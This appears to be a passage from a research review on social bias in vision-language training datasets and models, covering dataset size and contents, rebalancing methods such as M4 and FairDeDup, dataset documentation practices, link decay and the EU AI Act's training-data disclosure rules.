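Surveys of existing models give conflicting results on whether dataset size affects bias. Berg and colleagues found in 2022 that larger training sets were associated with less gender bias, but they had only nine CLIP models. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of size, but their regression controlled for dataset family, so it could detect an effect only within families that include datasets of several sizes. It could therefore have missed a moderate effect.

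A newer survey seems to favour large datasets. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models for their reliance on misleading cues. In one test, CelebA, models classify celebrities as blonde or not, and they are wrong most often about blonde men. The other, UrbanCars, uses artificial pictures of a city car or a country vehicle, such as a pickup truck, in front of a street or a landscape and next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, for instance country vehicles with a city background and a city object.

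Across all the models, dataset size had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the CelebA score and 0.41 with the UrbanCars score. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The averages for models trained on CommonPool suggest a source for much of these correlations.

| Pairs from CommonPool | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
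| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| About 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

A model with 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet recognises hardly anything, so its failures are weak evidence about bias. The DataComp project also used larger models and longer training for its larger pools, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, the average fell from 79.0% to 76.0% on CelebA and rose from 60.3% to 62.2% on UrbanCars. Both changes are small compared with the variation between models trained on the same dataset.

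Very small datasets produce poor models. But the evidence doesn't support a general rule that adding data beyond a few hundred million pairs makes a model more or less biased. The best experiment found no effect on common stereotypes about gender and work.

### The same number of pairs, different contents

OpenAI's private dataset and LAION-400M both have about 400 million image-text pairs, so comparing models trained on them holds dataset size constant. In Al Sahili and colleagues' results for ViT-L/14, the gender skew in crime labels was about nine times as high with LAION-400M as with OpenAI's data on FairFace, and about 15 times as high on PATA. Switching to LAION made this skew worse in three of the four cases in the paper's table, although the abstract says the switch improves gender fairness. The switch reduced the racial skew in three of the four cases.

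Differences this large between datasets of equal size are good evidence that the contents matter, though they don't show which contents. They also fit the regression that links gender in LAION-400M's images to gender bias in CLIP. Separate teams trained the two sets of models, so small differences in training could also contribute.

Sarridis and colleagues credit careful selection with a gain of 25 points on UrbanCars. Models trained on a filtered dataset called DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for a similarly sized dataset that the researchers describe as unfiltered. They call the gap "attributable to curation alone", which is too strong, because the makers of DFNDR-2B also added output from other models to the selected pairs, and the averages come from different model designs. DFN-2B, made with Fang and colleagues' learned filter but without those additions, averaged 62.8%.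 DataComp-1B, which had a quality filter, averaged 62.0%, as did a sample of CommonPool of roughly the same size that, by the researchers' description, had no such filter.

A dataset can also be good by one measure of bias and bad by another. Models trained on DFN-5B, a larger dataset from the same learned filter, had the highest average on CelebA, at 86.2%. But data from this filter was linked to the strongest associations in Ghate and colleagues' tests of pleasant and unpleasant words. The two results are compatible because a model can reliably recognise a blonde man's hair colour and still associate his group with pleasant words more closely than it does another group.

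### Does a larger model learn more of the bias?

A model with more parameters can store more detail about its training data, including stereotypes, but it may also learn to tell relevant details from irrelevant ones. Al Sahili and colleagues found both lower and higher bias in larger models. With OpenAI's data, moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 cut the gender skew in crime labels to about a fifth of its level in the smaller model. With LAION's data, the larger model had a higher gender skew in three of four comparisons and a higher racial skew in all four.

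Because of such interactions, a dataset's effect on a small model may not hold for a large one. In the portrait test, too, switching to LAION-2B-en lowered the rate of "criminal" labels for men in the smaller models and raised it in the larger one. Each study tested only one large design, so the cause could be the number of parameters or something else about ViT-L/14.

Across the models Sarridis and colleagues tested, the number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, 0.48 with the CelebA score and only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model did better on ImageNet in 25, by an average of 2.6 points. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and was 4.2 points worse on average.

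The split is too even to support the researchers' claim that larger models reduce performance on UrbanCars. Four models trained on LAION-2B, in order of size, scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. The results vary so much that including a few more models could easily change the sign of the average effect.

The researchers' explanation for the missing benefit is more convincing. Larger models seem better at using context, which helps when the context fits. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on UrbanCars pictures where both the background and the extra object matched the car, and 0.16 where both conflicted with it.

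A developer can't tell from ImageNet accuracy which large model will resist misleading cues. Three of the models scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%. The last score is below the 50% expected from random guessing, since the test has only two possible answers.

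## Can rebalancing the data remove the bias?

If a dataset's contents affect bias more than its size does, developers may be able to reduce bias by changing who appears in the data and with which concepts. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this with Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), which is meant to bring groups to proportions the developer chooses and to break the link between a group and a concept. By contrast, OpenAI's reweighting for DALL-E 2 only restored the proportions that existed before filtering, and MetaCLIP's cap only limits how many captions a common word brings in.

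### How M4 chooses which pairs to keep

M4 gives every image-text pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. As in the earlier formulas for bias, $s_k$ marks group $k$, $\pi_k$ is its target share and $y_r$ marks concept $r$. The weights should meet two conditions for every group and concept, within small tolerances $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\bigr|\le\epsilon_R\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\bigr|\le\epsilon_D$$

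The first average is zero when group $k$ has its target share of the kept pairs. The second is zero when the group has the same share of the kept pairs involving concept $r$. For example, if half of the people in the kept pairs are women, half of the engineers must be women too.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 pictures of one person each, with 80 engineers among 800 men and 4 among 200 women. With a target of 50% for each gender, the weights that keep the most pictures are these:

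| | Pictures before | Weight | Pictures kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Other men | 720 | 0.27 | 196 |
| Female engineers | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Other women | 196 | 1 | 196 |

Engineers now make up 2% of each gender, so both biases are zero, whereas deleting men at random removed only the representation bias. But balancing also discarded most of the data, leaving only 400 of the 1,000 pictures and 8 of the 84 engineers.

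M4 had to remove a much smaller share of WebLI and could keep 90% of the pairs, probably because most web pictures don't show a recognisable man or woman. In one demonstration, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set the target at just 12% of all pairs for each gender.

M4 needs labels for gender and occupation before it can balance them. A classifier labels each image, and a text search labels each caption. The method keeps the two sets of labels separate because merging them can hide a correlation that exists only in the images or only in the captions. Sometimes no set of weights can satisfy every condition, so M4 penalizes violations to keep them small instead of requiring that there be none.

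### What balanced data changed in CLIP

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 CLIP models, each on 1 billion English-captioned pairs from WebLI, counting repeats. They compared the original data with a version balanced for gender and occupation. A third version was also balanced for about 40 proxies suggested by a language model, such as briefcases, microscopes and tools, which might indirectly link a gender with an occupation. To test whether timing mattered, they switched some models between the original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of training.

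To measure representation bias, the researchers had the models match either "man" or "woman" to each of 8,000 ImageNet pictures. Neither word fits a picture of a car better than the other, so an overall preference for one suggests bias. Balancing the data reduced this preference, and balancing the proxies as well tended to reduce it further. The result depended heavily on the data used last, even if it made up only the final 10% of training. Fine-tuning an existing model on balanced data is therefore an effective remedy for this bias, but fine-tuning a balanced model on ordinary web data can bring the bias back.

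The researchers also measured association bias, which is how much more strongly each model linked occupations with pictures of one gender than with pictures of the other. Balanced data reduced this bias too, but only in proportion to the time a model spent training on that data, whether that time came first or last, so a short period of fine-tuning achieves little. One possible reason is that a general preference for the word "man" is a single tendency, while a model has to relearn its link between gender and each occupation from image-text pairs that involve that occupation.

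Association bias was worse when the proxies were balanced too than when only gender and occupation were balanced. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra conditions compete with the original ones. If M4 can't satisfy all of them, it may leave some of the link between women and nursing in place to weaken a link between women and sewing machines.

The balanced models could still tell men from women about as well as the others, so their lower bias did not come from losing the ability to recognize gender. They were better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. M4 had removed about a quarter of the adults that a detector found in the images. That does little harm on ImageNet, which contains few people, but over 40% of COCO's images have captions that mention people.

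The researchers confirmed this explanation by randomly deleting pairs with people, which produced the same pattern. So the gain on ImageNet is no evidence that fairer data are better in general. Performance changed much less when they kept the pairs and replaced words such as "she" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones. They left this approach for future work.

In a final experiment, they removed poorly matched pairs with a quality filter and trained the newer SigLIP design on 10 billion pairs, including repeats. To measure association bias, they showed the model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which was, for instance, the nurse. The first three rows of the table show the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

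| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Original data | Balanced data, with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest occupation gap, FairFace portraits | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Largest occupation gap, UTKFace portraits | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Largest occupation gap, everyday photographs (MIAP) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
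| COCO, right image among the top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |

Balancing no longer made the model worse at matching images with captions, but the filter and the new design were introduced together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Most of the association bias remained. A gap of 29.9 points means the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time, compared with 69% before.

### What happened in SigLIP 2

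Google used the same balancing method for a family of models that anyone can download. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a large drop in representation bias on random objects. The figures below show how far each model's choices were from an even split between men and women.

| Size of image encoder | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B/16 (86 million parameters) | 35.6 points | 19.4 points |
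| L/16 (303 million) | 35.5 points | 7.3 points |
| So400m/14 (400 million) | 33.3 points | 7.4 points |
| g/16 (1 billion) | not made | 7.9 points |

The original SigLIP L/16 model associated a random picture with men about 85% of the time, compared with about 57% for the SigLIP 2 version. The two models also differ in their languages and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing. But adding languages can't explain the drop, because an earlier multilingual version of SigLIP without the balancing had a bias of 37.3 points. Balancing is the most likely cause, and the result agrees with the experiments on CLIP.

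Tschannen and colleagues attribute the weaker result for the smallest models (the B models) to their size, but a difference in fine-tuning fits the figures better. Size made little difference in the original SigLIP, and in SigLIP 2 the bias doesn't fall any further above L/16. Only the B models went through an extra round of fine-tuning, on examples that a larger model had selected as useful. If representation bias depends on the last data a model was trained on, that selection could have undone part of the balancing. Measuring the B models' bias before and after this round would show whether it did.

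The results for SigLIP 2 include no measure of association bias, the kind that balancing reduces less. The gap in accuracy between rich and poor homes on Dollar Street fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 points for L/16. M4 balanced gender and occupation, not income, so there was little reason to expect a larger drop.

### Why a balanced dataset can still produce a biased model

Even after the data is balanced, a model can still link a group to an occupation through a proxy, meaning something else associated with both. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Even if half of the pilots in the data are women, cockpits look like machines, and other pictures of machines may mostly show men, so the model may still associate pilots with men. Balancing the pictures of machines as well would remove this link, but no list of proxies is complete, and balancing only some of them can even strengthen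 the link that remains.

Combinations of objects cause a similar problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and each set includes 50 pictures with a dog and 50 with a couch, so each object is balanced by gender. If the men's pictures always have both objects or neither, and the women's always have exactly one, the combination still reveals the person's gender every time. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out that models can use such combinations, along with unlabelled properties such as an image's colours or the distance between a person and an object.

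Balancing more combinations at once soon runs into a shortage of examples. The four female engineers in the worked example might include one who is over 50 and none who is Black. Weighting a nearly empty category trains the model on the same few pictures repeatedly. Taylor and colleagues found the word "transgender" in the captions of only nine of the roughly 625,000 images that LAION's aesthetic filter scored highest. To raise these to 1% of the training examples, a developer would have to count each one about 700 times, which would teach the model little about transgender people beyond those nine pictures.

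### Removing duplicates without removing people

Developers also change the balance of a dataset when they delete near-duplicates to save computing time. SemDeDup removes not only exact copies but also different pictures with almost the same content, such as photographs of doctors in similar poses. It computes a CLIP vector for each image, sorts the images into clusters, and finds groups of very similar images within each cluster. It keeps only the image in each group that is farthest from the cluster's centre. If a group includes both male and female doctors, which image stays depends on that distance.

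In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) used SemDeDup to delete half of the 375 million LAION-400M pairs they could still download. They trained one CLIP model on all 375 million pairs and another on the remaining half. The two models' scores on six standard tests differed by less than half a percentage point, so a developer looking only at these tests would see no harm from the deletion.

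The researchers then proposed a different rule for choosing which duplicate to keep. They wrote captions for 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and computed a vector for each combination. Within each cluster, their software tracks how closely the images kept so far match each combination, on average. For the next group of duplicates, it finds the combination with the lowest average and keeps the image that best matches that combination. If few of the images kept from a cluster of medical workers resemble older women, the software keeps an image of an older woman next.

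The software rebalances each cluster separately. Otherwise, it could make up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses, which would balance the totals but strengthen the stereotype.

The three models were tested on recognising the activity or job of people in photographs, across 52 categories. Each figure in the table is the difference in accuracy between two groups of people, in percentage points.

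| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, average category | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Men and women, worst category | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average category | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin, worst category | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average category | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average category | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

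Ordinary deduplication widened the gender gap, and FairDeDup reversed some or all of that. Its results for age were mixed. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the table covers only one trained model per dataset.

A smaller test supports the explanation that deduplication removes under-represented people. Slyman and colleagues applied both methods ten times to a dataset with human labels for each person's apparent gender. The share of people not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup, so the loss was over a third smaller with FairDeDup.

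FairDeDup chooses which pictures to keep within each cluster, so it can't balance male dancers against female dancers if the clustering puts them in separate clusters. It also relies on CLIP to score how well each picture matches a description of a group. CLIP gives some phrases lower scores than others whatever the picture shows, so FairDeDup could keep favouring a description because of its wording, even after the group is well represented.

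### Filling the gaps with synthetic pictures

Image generators can supply examples that the web lacks. Hirota and colleagues started with 28,487 COCO photographs whose captions mention a person's gender. They masked the most prominent people and used a generator to fill each gap with a synthetic man or woman. Each gender therefore appears equally often in the same kitchen or street, with the same objects and colours, even those nobody has labelled. Using synthetic people also avoids altering a real person's appearance without consent.

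The generator has stereotypes of its own, such as dressing women in brighter clothes. The researchers therefore made 30 versions for each gender and ranked them by how well they matched the prompt, kept the original objects and kept the original colours. They used the best version of each to train image classifiers, with these results for one common design, ResNet-50:

| Training data | Accuracy at finding objects | Gender guess ratio | Gender leakage |
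|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Common combinations deleted | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Original photographs plus synthetic people | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Synthetic people only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

To calculate the guess ratio, the researchers hid the people in test photographs and had the model guess their gender from the surroundings. A ratio of 6.3 means the model guessed one gender 6.3 times as often as the other, while a ratio of 1 would mean it guessed both equally often. Leakage measures how much better a person's gender can be predicted from the objects a model reports than from the objects actually in the photograph.

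Replacing everyone with synthetic people almost removed the skew in the guesses, with little loss of accuracy. Adding synthetic people to the real photographs worked less well. One likely reason is that if most real surfers are men, for example, most of the added ones are women, so a model can treat traces of editing as a sign of gender.

Doing this for a web-scale dataset would be expensive. Hirota and colleagues had to generate about 1.7 million pictures for their small collection, and doing the same for the pictures of people in LAION-400M would require more than 6 billion. Their test also does not show whether a CLIP model trained from scratch would benefit as much as a classifier fine-tuned on 51 kinds of object.

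A more radical option is to replace the whole dataset, captions included. *PolyGen* (Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write captions and four image generators to illustrate them. CLIP did better when trained on this mixture than on pictures from a single generator, because it could no longer rely on one generator's typical textures. But models trained only on synthetic data still do worse than those trained on real pictures. Using several generators also helps only with flaws that differ between them. If all four tend to draw engineers as men, the combined dataset will also mostly show engineers as men, unless the captions specify otherwise.

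### Equal shares or population shares?

All these methods need a target, and reasonable targets can conflict. In Girrbach and colleagues' counts for LAION-400M, captions of pictures with people name India and the United States almost equally often. The two countries are balanced if the target is an equal share for every country, but not if it is a share proportional to population.

The best proportions to aim for depend partly on what the model is for. A recognition model needs enough examples of each group to learn from, and matching a small minority's share of the population may provide far too few. Users of an image generator see the proportions directly in its output. A company that makes illustrations for careers advice may want as many female as male engineers, while a researcher illustrating today's workforce may not.

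M4's second condition gives every occupation the same gender split as the data as a whole. A developer who wanted each occupation to match real employment figures would have to change the formula and set a separate target for each one. Some associations should be kept, such as the one between pregnancy and women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave open which associations are acceptable.

In practice, developers decide what to balance. In the M4 experiments, researchers chose gender and occupation, and a language model chose the proxies. Slyman and colleagues let users describe the groups in ordinary words, which makes the choice easier to change, but the dataset's builders still make it. The people in the pictures have no say in the target or in the labels that software gives them. Labels that people choose for themselves would solve part of this problem, but they exist only for small collections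 of volunteers, not for billions of pictures from the web.

### When more pictures bring other harms

Rebalancing usually assumes that a group benefits from appearing more often in the data. Taylor and colleagues warn that including more women in image generators' training data could worsen sexual abuse with these tools. They point to apps that turn ordinary photographs into nudes, and to the thousands of men who, by early 2026, had begun using the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and girls and share them on X. They also cite the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann's criticism of efforts to include marginalised people in technologies that oppress them.

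This argument doesn't include a measurement of the risk, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know whether such commercial models use LAION's data or its aesthetic filter. The extra risk from rebalancing is probably small for women in general, since generators already draw women convincingly. It could be larger for a small community that current models draw badly, because better training data would also make fake pictures of its members more believable.

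Leaving a group out doesn't reliably protect it either. Many of the LAION-400M captions that mention sexual identities are pornographic, so a model trained on few other examples learns mostly from those. Adding ordinary photographs would weaken that association, but adding unfiltered web images that match the same words could strengthen it. A developer who only counts how often a group appears can't tell which kind of image was added, or whether the people in the added photographs agreed to their use.

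## What should dataset documentation record, and what must be disclosed by law?

Developers who build on someone else's dataset rely on its makers to record where the images came from and what they removed. Machine learning had no standard way to do this when Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed one in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results.

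### What the formats ask for

A datasheet has more than fifty questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and processed it, what people should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. Gebru and colleagues advise makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the answers can still change their plans. For the same reason, they don't want software to fill in the form. When they tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that had their own section, so the researchers spread these questions through the rest of the form.

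*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes two other formats from 2018. Data statements, designed for text, record which variety of a language a dataset contains and who its speakers are. A data statement for LAION-5B would have to specify more than "English", because that label covers captions from Lagos, Delhi and Texas. Dataset nutrition labels consist mainly of numbers, such as how often each value of a variable occurs and which values occur together. This format suits representation bias and association bias best, because both are calculated from such counts, but somebody first has to label the people in the pictures. Data cards, which Google introduced, are a shorter version of the datasheet.

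These formats are all written for people to read. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) proposed one that software can read as well. A Croissant file lists a dataset's name, licence and creators, its files, and the fields in each record, so that search engines can find the dataset and training software can load it. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) extends Croissant with fields on collection, preprocessing, annotators, limitations and sensitive personal information.

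The Croissant metadata format lets software find every dataset that has an entry on preprocessing. But the entry is ordinary prose, and "we removed poorly matched pairs with CLIP" would be enough to fill it, so the format doesn't make filters easier to compare.

### LAION-5B's datasheet and the later audits

LAION-5B came with a complete 59-question datasheet, and CommonPool's makers later answered the same questions. The table compares both sets of answers with what auditors looked for afterward.

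| What auditors wanted to know | Nearest question in the datasheet | LAION-5B | CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the data | Does the dataset identify subpopulations? | No labels provided | No labels provided |
| How the selection differs from the web | Is the sample representative of the larger set? | Size of the larger set only | Size of the larger set and of each cut |
| What the makers rejected | Did they save the raw data? | No | Not released, for safety reasons |
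| What the filter model learned from | None | – | – |

Dataset makers can answer the question about subpopulations truthfully without describing who is in the dataset, because they have to report how common each group is only if they say the dataset identifies groups. Schuhmann and colleagues correctly replied that they provide no markers of subpopulations. Girrbach and colleagues later had to label 200 million people to find out who was in LAION-400M.

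Gebru and colleagues ask dataset makers whether their selection represents the larger set (in geographic coverage, for instance), how they checked this, and, if it isn't representative, why not. A full answer would have come close to giving pass rates, but Schuhmann and colleagues answered only that they kept 5.8 billion of more than 50 billion images.

The section on processing is more misleading. Its question covers any cleaning, including the removal of examples, and the answer begins "No preprocessing or labelling is done" before mentioning safety removals and tags. The CLIP filter, which removed almost nine in ten images, appears with both its thresholds under an earlier question about how LAION acquired the data. Someone who read only the processing section would think LAION-5B was nearly raw web data.

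In their answer on the dataset's impact, Schuhmann and colleagues warned that the biases of CLIP and the web "may become amplified" when a filter turns raw data into a dataset. Hong and colleagues later measured this effect in CommonPool. Schuhmann and colleagues didn't measure it themselves, and because they hadn't saved the rejected pairs, nobody could measure it for LAION-5B afterwards.

The standard datasheet has no questions about what a filter model was trained on, how many pairs each step removed, or whose pairs those were. Gebru and colleagues wrote it before CLIP existed and expected dataset makers to adapt it to their field. Even if asked about its filter model, CLIP, LAION could have given little more than the name, because OpenAI has never released CLIP's training data.

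The datasheets also show how one project can rely on another's ethical clearance. Schuhmann and colleagues reported that the University of Washington had told them their work needed no review, because the data were public and the researchers did not intervene in anyone's life. They also reported that reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had found no serious ethical issues. Gadre and colleagues cited both decisions in CommonPool's datasheet and acknowledged that they had no formal ethics review of their own. Seven months after CommonPool's release, LAION withdrew LAION-5B over the links to child abuse images.

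### Where later documentation improved

CommonPool's datasheet gives a count for every cut. Gadre and colleagues found about 88 billion candidate pairs, tried to download 40 billion, obtained 16.8 billion, had 13.1 billion left after safety filtering and the removal of test images, and kept 12.8 billion. They chose at random which pairs to download and which to keep at the end, so those two cuts should leave each group's share about the same. Any bias that arose after the candidates were found must therefore come from failed downloads or from safety filtering and the removal of test images, mostly the former of these two filters. The links that the safety filter flagged are secret, so outsiders can't work out whom it removed.

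Gadre and colleagues also tested trained models on portraits of different groups of people, which few dataset makers do. Each model matched portraits to descriptions such as "black woman" and "indian man" or to three crime labels. Their best model trained on filtered CommonPool data gave a crime label to 24.3% of the White faces in FairFace and 4.4% of the Black ones. A new model, trained after they added four outside collections to the data, gave a crime label to 16.8% of White, 18.4% of Black and 35.3% of Southeast Asian faces.

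These results differ sharply from those of the portrait audit of models trained on LAION's data, in which Black men received the "criminal" label most often. One likely reason is that the labels in this test included a harmless description for every group. Another is that CommonPool's download tool blurs faces. A developer who turns the blurring off can't assume that the documented results still hold.

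In its release note for Re-LAION-5B, LAION published the thresholds for both versions and a dated log of every hash list it used, but the note's totals don't add up. The original dataset had 5.85 billion pairs and the note gives 5,526,641,167 for the new one, a drop of more than 320 million. The filters it describes removed 65 million or 176 million pairs, depending on the version, and LAION doesn't explain the rest of the drop.

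The figures of 65 million and 176 million also look like estimates scaled up from the English part of the dataset. LAION counted 22.42 million removals in that part, which it gives as 1.121% of 2 billion pairs, and 1.121% of 5.8 billion is 65 million. The 176 million figure can be derived in the same way. If LAION did calculate them like this, it has not published how many pairs the filters removed from the multilingual part, where a classifier could well make different errors. The note gives no breakdown by group of people either.

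The datasheet and the 2024 note conflict even on dates. According to the datasheet, LAION finished filtering in January 2022 and released the dataset that March, but the note describes material from web archives up to September 2022.

### How completely do makers fill in the forms?

LAION and the DataComp team documented their work better than most. Datasets on Hugging Face are usually documented in a dataset card, a page for which the site suggests five sections. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023 and found that only 30.9% had a non-empty card. Of the 100 non-empty cards for the most-downloaded datasets, 86.0% had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of the non-empty cards for datasets with no downloads.

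Even the popular datasets' cards contained little about bias. Yang and colleagues found that the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%. A card can therefore count as complete with only a sentence or two on bias.

By September 2026 the site had over a million datasets, 71% of them with a card, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026). The study didn't check whether the cards were empty. In 2023, 58% of datasets had a card, and almost half of the cards were empty. The paper also cites a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which only 3.47% described the source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

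Research papers are more informative than cards. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, checked 602 dataset papers for the information that belongs in Croissant's 30 fields, and found an average of 64% of it. Over 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter reported on missing data or on when the data was collected. An AI model extracted the entries, and people checked them for only 102 of the papers, so these figures are approximate.

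The people who checked the summaries often disagreed about preprocessing, the field where a filter would be recorded. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 for that field and 0.96 for whether a dataset is still being updated. These were trained readers with the paper in front of them, so a developer who skims a card is unlikely to learn much about the filter.

Since 2026, NeurIPS has required a Croissant file with responsible-AI fields for every new dataset. But Arda and colleagues point out that platforms such as Hugging Face can automatically generate only the technical fields. The tool described in *Croissant Baker* (2026) likewise includes responsible-AI entries only if the user supplies them. A person therefore still has to write these entries, and a program can't extract a pass rate if the dataset's makers never calculated it.

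### Does documentation change what developers do?

There is little evidence that documentation affects which datasets developers choose or what they build with them. Datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads in Yang and colleagues' study, but this doesn't show that developers choose datasets for their documentation. Makers of popular datasets have more reason to write a card, and 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads. Testing the effect of documentation would require giving developers the same dataset with different documentation and comparing what they built.

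LAION-5B's datasheet recommends the dataset for research only and states that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using it as it is. Stability AI, which had sponsored the dataset together with Hugging Face, kept training image generators on it and released them to the public. The company could reply that it used filtered subsets, not the dataset as it was. LAION's warning also had no legal force, because it had released the metadata table under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that permits commercial use.

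Published criticism seems to have had more effect. Gadre and colleagues cite the 2021 audit of LAION-400M in their datasheet, and describe their stricter safety filtering and face blurring as improvements on LAION's practice. That audit was possible because LAION had published the data. Documentation and openness may therefore work mainly by helping outsiders find faults, and less by prompting makers to reflect, the purpose Gebru and colleagues put first.

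### A list of links changes every year

LAION-5B and CommonPool consist of links, so their contents depend on when someone downloads them. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried 1,004,277 links from Re-LAION-5B for their study of faces and obtained 464,161 images (46%). They compared each image's hash with LAION's records, so they may also have lost images that a website had since resized or recompressed.

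They used the 2024 re-release, so the links were roughly two and a half to four years old. If links fail at a steady rate, 18% to 27% stopped working each year. CommonPool's reported loss of 22.3% by June 2024 implies a slightly slower rate of 15% to 18% a year.

A loss of half the pictures would hardly matter for bias if it were random. If some groups' links fail sooner, the group shares change:

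$$\text{share now}=\text{original share}\times\frac{\text{share of the group's links that still work}}{\text{share of all links that still work}}$$

Suppose pictures from one region made up 10% of the dataset, and 30% of their links still work, compared with 46% of all links. The region's share has then fallen to 6.5% without anyone applying a filter.

Language seems to have had little influence on which links still worked. The researchers retrieved 45.4% of the images in the English part and 47.0% of those in the multilingual part, so the balance between the two parts changed by less than one percentage point. Nobody has published retrieval rates by gender, race or country. Researchers who labelled people in an earlier download could calculate these rates by testing which of their links still work.

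Link decay also makes models harder to compare. Girrbach and colleagues had been able to download 376 million of LAION-400M's 413 million images by September 2022. A team that trains on the same list today gets fewer pictures and perhaps a different mix of people, so a change in bias could come from the new model or from the missing pictures. Hashes can show that a picture has changed, but they can't restore the original.

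Publishing the images themselves would preserve the dataset permanently, but it would also keep pictures available against the wishes of people who had withdrawn them. Schuhmann and colleagues explain that anyone who gets a picture taken down from a website also removes it from LAION-5B for later users, because the dataset contains only the link. Some of the dataset's decay therefore comes from people withdrawing their pictures. Both teams said that their datasets were too large to archive.

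### From naming the data to "publicly available data"

Documentation can't help if developers don't say which dataset they used. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI named LAION-5B and gave the exact threshold of its safety filter, so anyone with LAION's table could work out which image-text pairs the company had excluded. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it referred to "filtered publicly available data" without specifying the type of filter, how strict it was or what it was applied to.

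Lawsuits over copyrighted images against LAION and Stability AI were part of the scrutiny that may have made companies more secretive, as Taylor and colleagues note. Gebru and colleagues warned in 2018 that a datasheet could expose its publisher to legal risks. Developers who disclose their data are much more likely to be audited and sued than those who don't, so voluntary disclosure tends to shrink just when people start to use the information, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

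### What the EU's AI Act makes public

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. As Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain, this duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from much of the article but must still publish the summary.

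It isn't always clear which models count as general-purpose. The Act's definition sets no computing threshold, but the Commission's non-binding guidance uses 10²³ training operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a developer on Hugging Face who had mistaken this figure for part of the law and declared a model exempt.

Providers must use a form that the European Commission published in July 2025. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as "a common minimal baseline". Providers give the types and overall size of their data, name the large public datasets they used, and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that they must also list the websites that supplied the most data.

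The public would learn from the summary whether a model was trained on LAION's data, which the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large does not disclose. If it was, researchers could apply existing audits to the model with more confidence. The list of websites could show whether shops and stock-photo agencies dominate the data, as they tend to after CLIP filtering.

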